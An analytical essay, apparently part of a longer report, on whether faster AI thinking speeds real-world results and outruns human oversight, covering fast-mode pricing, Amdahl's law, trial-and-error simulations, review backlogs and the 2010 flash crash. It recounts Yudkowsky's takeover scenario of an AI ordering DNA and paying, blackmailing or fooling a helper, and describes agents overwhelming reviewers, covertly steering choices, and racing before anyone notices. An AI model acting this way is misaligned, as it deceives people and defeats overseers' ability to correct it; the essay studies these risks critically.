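AI companies now sell speed separately. The table lists faster versions of leading models from 2026, with prices for the tokens they write.

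| Faster version | Date | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | February | 2.5 times | 6 times | $150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August | up to 14 times | not announced | not announced |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | September | about 1.6 times | 2 times | $100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | October | up to 8 times | 6 times | $60 |
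| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | November | up to 2.5 times | 2 times | $80 |

The February price comes from Willison, and the price of GPT-6.1 Sol comes from *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to AI services, measured the fast version of GPT-6 Astra at 84 tokens a second. The speed given for Astra is a rough comparison of that figure with the standard version's 54 tokens a second.

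Faster processing costs more because fewer customers can share the chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also offers half-price processing for people who don't mind waiting. The premium for speed has fallen quickly. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a 2.5-fold speed-up in February and twice the normal price by November.

Fast thinking is already cheap by human standards. A model writing 750 tokens a second at $60 per million tokens would cost $162 an hour, not counting the charge for text it reads. In that hour it would write as many words as a person could speak in about 190 hours, for less than a dollar per hour of speech.

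Even when the model stays the same, a customer may not notice the full speed-up. Anthropic's *Fast mode* explains that the faster setting mainly speeds up writing the answer and does less to shorten the wait before the first token, which makes up most of the delay when the model gives a short answer about a long document.

Developers can also make a system faster by accepting worse answers. OpenAI's Codex-Spark, which writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, is a smaller version of a slower model. When Willison asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it quickly produced an orange duck whose body had merged with the frame. The slower model drew a much better pelican.

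Customers can also set a model to think less. The top model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard scores 65, at 41.5 minutes and $26.54 per task. The next model listed scores 62, at 14.1 minutes and $4. For three more points, the top model takes about three times as long and costs nearly seven times as much.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for work in which a person is waiting, such as debugging a program with the model, and standard speed for long tasks that the model does on its own. People who make the speed argument worry about these long, unsupervised tasks, for which customers currently have the least reason to pay for speed. A company racing a competitor, or an AI trying to finish before someone noticed, would choose speed for them.

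### Going faster

Hardware is the most direct way to raise serial speed. Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, describes a plan to reach up to 3,000 tokens a second by running each stage of inference on the kind of chip that suits it best. That would be about 750 times the speed of speech. This speed is a target, although some private customers already use the combined system.

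Models could also write many tokens at once. A diffusion model starts with a passage of blank tokens and fills in a share of them on each run. If it fills in a tenth each time, the whole passage takes ten runs, however long it is. Willison tried DiffusionGemma, a small diffusion model from Google, and got 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, nearly 550 a second. But the leading models still write one token at a time, and it isn't clear that a model can fill in a long argument many tokens at once, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

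The easiest improvement would be to use fewer tokens. A model that reached the same conclusion with a third of the reasoning would think three times as fast on the same chips, though it would produce the same number of tokens per second. Astra and Fable 5.1 differed in token use by about that much. A system that wrote 3,000 tokens a second and needed only a third as many would match a present-day model writing 9,000 a second, or about 2,250 times the speed of speech. Nobody has shown that the most capable models can do both, but neither would require chips to come close to their physical limits.

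The fastest versions of AI models may not be on sale. According to Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using the faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 before customers could buy it.

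## Whether faster thinking brings faster results

An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person will not necessarily develop a drug 1,000 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much of the job is thinking rather than waiting for a laboratory, a delivery or a signature.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes people ten days, nine spent thinking and one waiting for a laboratory. An AI would finish the thinking in 78 seconds at *k* = 10,000 and in less than a tenth of a second at *k* = 10 million. Either way, the project would still take about a day, because the laboratory would be no faster.

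Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. He argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does nothing for the parts of a program that only one processor can work on. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

However large *k* becomes, the result can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

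| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 10,000 | *k* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

If a job is 90% thinking, an AI that thinks 10 million times faster than a human would save only about a minute a day compared with one that thinks 10,000 times faster. This weakens arguments that rely on enormous speed factors. But sceptics also gain little by showing that *k* will never reach 10,000, because an AI at *k* = 100 would already do the job 9.2 times faster, and the maximum is 10.

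Speeding up a small part of a job saves little time overall. *Superintelligence 6* describes a hypothetical case in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time. AI systems are also limited by the parts of a task that don't speed up. If GPT-5.6 Sol spends about 12% of its time on professional tasks doing something other than writing, even instant writing would make it only about 8 times as fast.

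The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but a faster thinker might plan better and need fewer experiments, or invent a quicker kind of experiment. Most disagreement about the results premise is over how much shorter the slow steps can get.

### Waiting for the cells

Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that faster thinking can't shorten research by much. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He says nobody could learn how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Biologists have to run experiments, and when the results conflict, they have to run more to sort them out. Each result takes days, months or years because a cell's metabolism goes at its own pace. Kelly also claims that particle physicists would learn nothing new without a collider, even if they were 1,000 times smarter.

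That last claim is too strong. Scientists often make discoveries in data that somebody else collected years earlier, and a fast reader could go through all of it. Much of the delay in a laboratory also has nothing to do with metabolism. Many human cells divide in about a day, but a biologist may wait six months for a grant to study them. Still, Kelly denies only that thinking alone could speed up science, and he is surely right about that.

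*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds building work to the list of delays. An AI that wanted a decisive advantage over everyone else would need power supplies, raw materials and factories, and probably employees to train and lawyers to obtain permits. Better technology could shorten this work, but someone would first have to build it with existing machines. According to the essay, the work would likely take years or decades.

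### A week by courier

Yudkowsky (2008) had replied to this kind of objection in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a mind that thought very fast would find human tools unbearably slow, so it would look for the quickest way to get faster ones. He called its goal "rapid infrastructure", the ability to change the outside world on a large scale and at high speed. His main candidate was molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. The slow steps that limit overall speed under Amdahl's law would hold the AI back only until it had such machines, and after that events would run at its pace instead of ours.

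Yudkowsky gave an example, which is also roughly how the humans escape in *That Alien Message*. The AI works out how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, some of which advertised 72-hour service. It pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing the vials they send. The mixture forms a primitive machine that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and this machine builds better ones. He guessed that this would take about a week. At *k* = 1 million, a week is about 19,000 years of thinking, and he expected that even he would come up with a better plan in that time.

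Protein folding looked like a formidable obstacle in 2008 but has turned out to be one of the easier steps. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, which in some ways would have taken experimenters millions of years. But AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Predicting a protein's shape is also much easier than designing a set of proteins that will assemble themselves into a factory.

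The timetable holds only if the first design works. If only the twentieth worked, and each attempt took a week, the AI would need twenty weeks whether it thought a thousand or a million times faster than a person. It could order all twenty designs at once only if it could think of them without seeing how earlier ones failed. The number of attempts depends mainly on how well the AI can predict what proteins will do, and extra thinking time improves those predictions only as far as existing data allow.

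The plan also needs a helper who asks no questions, laboratories that don't check their orders closely, and a kind of machine that nobody has built. In the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, the essay's author objected that a few vials contain very little protein. One reader replied that machines that double in number every 100 seconds could start from almost nothing and use uranium from the sea to produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours.

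Another commenter doubted that protein machines would survive among microbes ready to eat them, and also calculated how much seawater they would need to extract uranium for bombs. Seawater contains about 3 micrograms of uranium per litre, and only 0.72% of that is the type needed for a bomb. At that concentration, one bomb would require nearly 2 cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million bombs would require about half the Mediterranean. The commenter's own answer was ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Even if the machines multiplied very quickly, they would still have to wait for enough seawater to reach them.

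Yudkowsky admitted that he had simply imagined the scenario, and said that an AI would choose another path if one was blocked. This claim is hard to refute because nobody can rule out every path, but it gives no reason to think that any of them would take only a week.

### A model of trial and error

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) examines the dispute with a computer simulation. Hendrik Luuk works for the drug company Pfizer, and drug developers are used to waiting for experiments. Chemists may need days or weeks to make a new compound, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. A company that ran a thousand trials at once would still wait years for the first result.

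In the simulation, a simple program called an agent faces 100 hypotheses. Some improve its score when it adopts them, by an amount that depends on which others it has already adopted. In most versions, Luuk also included duds, which never help. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity without two thousand years of other people's mathematics and measurements.

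The agent picks one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Luuk treats β as the agent's intelligence. Testing a hypothesis takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, however intelligent the agent is. The agent keeps the hypothesis if it raises the score, and otherwise has wasted the time.

If a share *r* of the available hypotheses would help, the chance of picking a helpful one is:

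β + (1 − β) × *r*

Luuk gives a "regular" agent β = 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one β = 0.9. The ratio of their chances is the superintelligent agent's advantage:

(0.9 + 0.1*r*) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

When every hypothesis helps, *r* is 1 and the advantage disappears. When half of them help, the superintelligent agent is 1.7 times as fast. As helpful hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches its maximum of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

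Luuk ran six versions of the problem 100 times each, at five levels of intelligence, and recorded how long the agents took to find every improvement available to them. Two versions included compulsory delays for authorisation.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 70% already known, 3 duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
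| Digital, 10% known, 9 duds per real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, 9 duds per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis (β = 1) needed 902 units of time in the physical setting without delays, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

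Luuk sees a dilemma here for people who expect a fast takeoff. Adding duds to the easiest problem raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, but it did so by slowing the regular agent, and the superintelligent agent also got slightly slower. An agent can therefore have a huge advantage over people and still make slow progress, if people would have been slower still. The point is useful and would hold even if the numbers changed a fair amount.

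Other results come straight from the assumptions. The ceiling is 9 because Luuk chose β values of 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody knows a human scientist's β. When he compared the superintelligent agent with one at β = 0.009, the ceiling was 100 and the advantage reached 55. The physical setting takes nearly 100 times as long as the digital one mainly because he made each physical test take 100 times as long. Each test in the model also settles only one hypothesis, whereas a well-designed experiment may provide evidence about many.

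Luuk calls the fixed test time his strongest assumption. He accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. He argues that scientists would also have to test any new instrument, and at the old speed. But they would have to do so only once, and Yudkowsky argued that once might be enough. We therefore can't use the simulation to choose between Yudkowsky and Kelly, because Luuk built it on the assumption that Kelly is right about the slow steps.

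Luuk varied how well the agents choose. Their thinking takes no time, so the speed factor doesn't appear in the model. His superintelligent agent is closer to Bostrom's quality superintelligence than to a fast mind of ordinary ability.

Suppose each choice also takes 100 units of thought at human speed. An agent that thinks 10,000 times as fast (*k* = 10,000) would get through a hypothesis 100 times as fast in the digital setting, taking 1.01 units instead of 101. In the physical setting it would be only twice as fast, taking 100.01 units instead of 200. These gains multiply the advantage from choosing well, so a superintelligent agent that was also fast would outperform a regular agent by a factor of about 860 in the digital setting and 18 in the physical one.

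### Where there is less to wait for

Luuk exempts purely digital work from his argument, which is a large exemption. In mathematics, trial and error can run as fast as computers allow when a program checks the proofs. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic, for example, did not have to wait for a referee. Luuk answers that a theorem gives nobody power over the physical world until someone builds something with it. That is true of most theorems, but one that broke a widely used encryption method could do damage the same day.

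Faster thinking would also speed up software development, because a programmer can often test a change in seconds and an AI can test many versions at once. Some delays would remain, since large programs take time to run and customers take time to report problems, but the share of the work that speeds up is much higher than in biology.

Simulation could bring some of this speed to the physical sciences. But Kelly argues that a simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and that researchers still have to check it against the real process, which takes as long as it always did. A simulation that included every detail, Kelly adds, would run slower than reality.

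But a simulation can sometimes leave out details and still be accurate. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead in well under a second by ignoring nearly everything about the Sun and Moon except their masses and movements, and can check the method against recorded eclipses. Cells are much harder to simplify. MacAskill and Moorhouse think good simulations could often replace physical experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. In each field, the gain depends on how much scientists already know about which details they can safely leave out.

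### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security is a mixed case. An AI can find a flaw in a program quickly, because it can try an attack and see at once whether it works. Repair takes longer, because somebody has to read the report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, release it and persuade people to install it.

In 2026, AI found software flaws faster than people fixed them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

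A company with enough staff can fix more flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Repairs were therefore limited partly by a shortage of people and money, which is easier to overcome than the limit set by a cell's metabolism.

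An attacker doesn't have to wait for repairs, so the same AI could speed up attack much more than defence. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. That suggests roughly twice as many exploited flaws as the year before, which is bad but far from the hundredfold rise someone might expect from the models' speed. Attackers also have work to do besides finding flaws.

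### How much faster AI research has become

AI research matters most for the speed argument, because faster research could produce AI that does research faster still. It is also mostly digital, so it ought to be one of the fields where faster thinking brings faster results.

The most careful measurements show modest gains. METR (2026) compared how long experienced open-source programmers took to complete tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made the tasks take 19% *longer*. In a later study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had taken part in the earlier one and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025, possibly by much more than these results suggest, because the experiment tended to miss the programmers and tasks that AI helps most. It calls its data very weak evidence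 for the size of the gain.

Anthropic's researchers report far larger gains. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their median estimate in February 2026 was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that they later put the average for Claude Mythos Preview at four times. Todd doubts the gains are this large because METR had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague.

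In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and was similarly unimpressed. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, so its criticism was not that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

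Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's total output. His argument assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, and that some standard economic models apply. Others at METR disagree. When code takes almost no effort to write, people may write plenty that nobody would have bothered to write before.

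METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. METR's November report on AI capabilities found that the best models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. Success at such tasks does not necessarily speed up a whole research programme, because researchers also have to decide what to try, work with colleagues and wait for experiments, which in machine learning often take days.

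If Anthropic's researchers work two to four times as fast with AI, that is remarkable for a technology that was slowing programmers down in early 2025. The gain is still much smaller than the models' advantage in writing speed, since even an ordinary service writes 10 to 20 times as fast as people speak. Some of the gap must come from waiting for people and experiments, and some from work that the models still do badly.

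Faster research may also not keep speeding itself up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how the gains could shrink with each generation of AI researchers. The first might double the performance of the next, which might then improve its successor by only 1.5 times. Research will keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. Based on past gains in software efficiency, they put the chance of this at roughly even.

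### A century in a decade

The results premise, as stated, requires results to speed up about as much as thinking does, and for most work outside a computer they don't. But MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argue that a much smaller speed-up would transform the world. They think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress within a decade, only ten times the usual pace.

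To show what that would be like, they compress the century after 1925 into ten years. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. People first walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. They also suggest imagining the century at its ordinary pace, but with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, because human brains don't speed up to match.

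Their argument rests on the growing quantity of AI thinking rather than on a high *k*, although they mention speed as one of AI's advantages. Progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. On their conservative assumptions, once AI matches human researchers its research effort grows fivefold every year:

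5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million

That would be enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate, if thinking were all that mattered. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a margin of about a thousand.

The margin is less secure than it looks because it rests on an assumption, given without derivation, that ten times as much thinking can make up for the missing laboratories. If experiments are strictly required, the time they take limits the overall speed-up, as in Amdahl's law, and a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would help almost no more than a ten-thousand-fold one. A tenfold overall speed-up is possible only if the steps that can't go faster take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

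MacAskill and Moorhouse's best answer is that progress doesn't have to wait for its slowest field. Amdahl's law applies to steps that depend on one another, and mathematicians don't have to wait for drug trials. If fields responsible for half of all progress went 19 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, progress would be ten times as fast on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to learn much more from each experiment. When equipment is scarce and thinking is plentiful, it makes sense to devote the equivalent of millions of years of work to planning how to use the equipment.

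The average doesn't show which fields speed up, however. A century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would be very different from one that included penicillin and the atomic bomb. Even a speed-up well short of tenfold would still be large. If a fifth of the work could go no faster, progress could be at most five times as fast as usual, which would mean half a century of progress in ten years.

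MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the physical bottlenecks to ease too. In what they call an industrial explosion, robots would mine materials, build factories and assemble more robots, so industry could grow without waiting for human workers. General-purpose robots were still very clumsy when they wrote, but they were improving rapidly and could become much cheaper with mass production. Solar panels, for example, now cost less than a two-hundredth of their 1976 price per watt. People would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so the process would start fairly gradually. This is a slower version of Yudkowsky's rapid infrastructure, and people would be able to see the factories being built.

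## Whether human oversight can keep up

People who saw a factory being built would still have to work out what it was for, agree on a response and carry it out before the damage was beyond repair. According to the oversight premise, they could not do all this in time if the AI thought fast enough.

### Four steps and a deadline

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop of four steps. Overseers monitor a system, assess the risk when something seems wrong, decide what to do and intervene, then return to monitoring to see what changed. In one of the paper's examples, a radiologist spots an AI's mistake in reading a head scan, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to overrule the AI and corrects the report.

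All four steps have to finish before the harm becomes irreversible:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until irreversible harm

A faster AI shortens only the right-hand side, and only the time spent thinking. Suppose a harmful project takes 1,000 hours of thought and a week's wait for a delivery. Working without sleep, the AI would need about seven weeks at *k* = 1, a week and five hours at *k* = 200, and a week and six minutes at *k* = 10,000. Overseers who took three days to complete the four steps would be in time in all three cases. Without the delivery, they would be in time only at *k* = 1. The oversight premise is therefore much stronger for purely digital harm than for harm that requires building something.

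Overseers can also respond late when the harm is reversible. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from slower kinds, in which developers study days or weeks of results and retrain the system. A bank whose AI wrongly rejected applicants could find the pattern months later and reopen their cases, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

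### Delay and volume

A fast AI can defeat human oversight by getting a lot done while its overseers look at one thing, or by giving them too many things to look at, and these two problems have different remedies.

At *k* = 200, an AI that keeps working during a ten-minute review does most of a human working week:

10 minutes × 200 = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours

Hiring more reviewers hardly shortens the delay caused by human review, because the work is difficult to divide among people. Pausing the AI during the review prevents it from getting ahead of its reviewers, but loses the benefit of its speed.

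Real reviews often take longer than ten minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. An automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that, so most of the time passed after the review had begun. At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript (the record of what an AI did in one session) within a week.

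| Delay | Work done at *k* = 10 | Work done at *k* = 200 | Work done at *k* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review | 1.7 hours | 33 hours | 69 days |
| OpenAI's incident, about 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| Anthropic's week | 10 weeks | 3.8 years | 192 years |

The first column is closest to the AI services of 2026, which typically write 10 to 20 times as fast as people speak. The table assumes the AI works without a break and never waits for anything.

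Human oversight falls behind when an AI produces cases faster than people can review them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. If the AI produces a case every five minutes around the clock, 288 arrive each day and the backlog grows by 240. After 30 days the backlog is 7,200 cases, which would take the reviewer 150 days to clear even if no more arrived. With five more reviewers, the team could review all 288 cases each day. But a company can start another thousand copies of an AI in an afternoon, and it can't hire and train reviewers that quickly.

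Pistillo and colleagues worry about sudden surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people read 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks. They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough. A sensible company would switch the agents off long before the review was finished. People can sometimes act before they fully understand a problem, provided they are willing to lose the agents' work.

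### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, write about handing over AI research to AI agents. They report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the total must be 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million.

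Pistillo and colleagues take the 100,000 from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents. The 50 comes from the company's risk report of August 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same number and explains that it is so small because a second automated stage filters out false alarms before researchers who specialise in controlling AI read the rest. The flag count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the ratios are rough.

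Reviewing a tiny share of transcripts can be reasonable, as it is when a bank's fraud staff check a tiny share of card payments. It matters more whether the 50 include the dangerous transcripts, and the evidence on that is thin. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic did not extensively test the stages in which AI summarises the flags and people review them, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

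Human reviewers can be tested. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into its airport screeners' X-ray displays and records how often they notice. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in AI agents' work in the same way and counting how many get past both the monitoring systems and the human reviewers.

The third figure Pistillo and colleagues give is that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They quote it from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also gives it as a share of elapsed time, although the article's one-line description gives the figure as 80% of the *delays*, which is a different claim. The software engineer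 Lorin Hochstein, like Pistillo and colleagues, took the study to mean that the agents spend more time waiting than working.

Given the 80% figure, Anthropic's employees evidently see a good deal of what their agents do, since an agent can wait for a person only if a person is still involved. The 50 transcripts are the ones that specialists read for signs of danger. So people still direct much of the work, but very few check it for anything except whether it got done.

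They could not read all of it if they tried. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's estimates of how long a person would need to read what their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
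| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who wanted every word their agents wrote to be read would need to employ about ten full-time readers. Much of this text is working notes that nobody needs to see, but someone still has to pick out the parts that matter, and the agents are not much help with that. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger.

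### Why waiting pushes people out

A company would want fewer people in the process because time spent waiting for them limits how much a faster AI can speed up the whole job (Amdahl's law). If a job consists of 20 minutes of AI work and 80 minutes of waiting for a person, an infinitely fast AI would cut the total from 100 minutes to 80, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Removing the person instead would cut the total to 20 minutes, a speed-up of five times.

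The temptation to remove the person grows as the AI gets faster. If the AI did its 20 minutes of work in two, the job would take 82 minutes, and removing the person would make it 41 times as fast. Managers who have nothing against oversight could still remove the person to save time.

Pistillo and colleagues add that competition may discourage companies from keeping people in the process. AI companies expect that an early lead in using AI to build better AI could become permanent, so a company that keeps people involved may fear never catching up with one that doesn't. They report that the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An earlier study by Anthropic found that the number of actions its programming agent took between requests for human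 input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. People still make consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

The five-fold figure probably overstates the possible gain. Hochstein points out that the workforce study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle employee, an idle session costs very little and doesn't get bored. Someone who runs five sessions and answers them one at a time may not mind leaving the other four waiting. The person may also spend some of that time deciding what to ask for next, and a company that removed it would get results sooner, but they would be the wrong ones.

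*Measuring AI R&D Automation* leaves open whether oversight can keep pace with automated AI research. It proposes that companies track, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. The pressure on oversight is real, but Anthropic's figures come from one company that sells agents and uses them more heavily than almost anyone else.

### Oversight wears out the overseer

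The arithmetic so far treats every ten minutes of a reviewer's attention as equally effective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers become less effective the more they supervise automation, because the work weakens the skill and attention it requires.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. Operators of reliable systems also lose track of what is happening because they have little reason to follow it. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

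Mitchell and colleagues describe how human oversight of AI agents can weaken. An agent keeps asking for permission, nearly all of its requests are harmless, and the user stops reading them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers who supervised agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If developers then train the next system on careless approvals, the carelessness could carry over to that system.

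This position paper's evidence is uneven. Much of it concerns older kinds of automation or people's own reports of losing concentration. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which may not be very relevant to supervising agents. The programmers' shortcuts are more relevant, though experts also save time by using shortcuts that are usually right. In a more worrying trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents covertly favoured one option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

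Even a slow AI can cause these problems, just as a slow autopilot can make a pilot rusty, but speed adds to the strain. An agent that asks for approval after every hour's worth of human work would ask once an hour at human speed (*k* = 1). At 200 times human speed (*k* = 200), it would ask every 18 seconds, which is too often for anyone to exercise judgement each time for a whole afternoon.

Employers can counteract some of the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, giving them regular practice at the underlying work and building deliberate pauses into the software. These measures seem sensible, but they also make oversight slower and more expensive, which gives anyone who prioritises speed more reason to remove it.

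### Limits set in advance

Overseers don't have to think as fast as the AI if they make their decisions beforehand. Someone who gives an AI a payment card with a $100 limit has already decided how much it can spend, and the limit is the same at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10,000. Gaube and colleagues note that policies and guidelines can settle some interventions in advance. Permissions work the same way, since an AI doesn't gain them by thinking faster.

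Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or get wrong. A rule against everything unforeseen would be safe, but an agent bound by it couldn't do much. At a high *k*, an agent will take hours instead of years to run into the cases its overseers missed.

Companies could at least specify which decisions AI may never make, such as starting a large training run or weakening the oversight of other agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that it remains unclear which decisions companies will commit to reserving for humans. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" but has not named them.

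### Five seconds in 2010

Stock exchanges already set limits in advance on machines that act too fast for people to oversee. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American share prices fell to about 9% below its opening level, mostly within a few minutes, and then quickly recovered much of the loss.

According to the American regulators' report, one investor's program had begun selling a very large number of futures contracts (bets on future share prices) without regard to price or time. As buyers withdrew, high-speed trading programs rapidly passed the contracts back and forth. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in those contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

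No one did anything useful in those five seconds, which was too little time to work out what was happening. The exchange had already decided what to do when it adopted the rule, and the pause gave buyers a chance to return. Understanding came last, as regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. So the four steps can happen out of order, as long as someone has prepared the action in advance.

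The pause also did not apply to individual shares, and many of them kept falling, some to a penny. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares. Adding a missing rule after an accident is acceptable when people can undo the damage.

Exchanges also had a large advantage over anybody trying to stop an AI. Every trade in those futures contracts had to go through one exchange, which could halt trading, and no trading program had been built to keep going after a halt. A developer whose AI works inside its own data centre is in a fairly similar position, but if an AI has access to thousands of computers owned by different companies, no one can shut them all down.

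### Machines watching machines

A human reviewer can't read 50 million transcripts a week, but other AI systems can, at about the speed of the systems they monitor. OpenAI's monitor took at most 15 minutes in the incident described earlier. Some monitors also block individual actions before they happen, so the first four steps can happen without a person.

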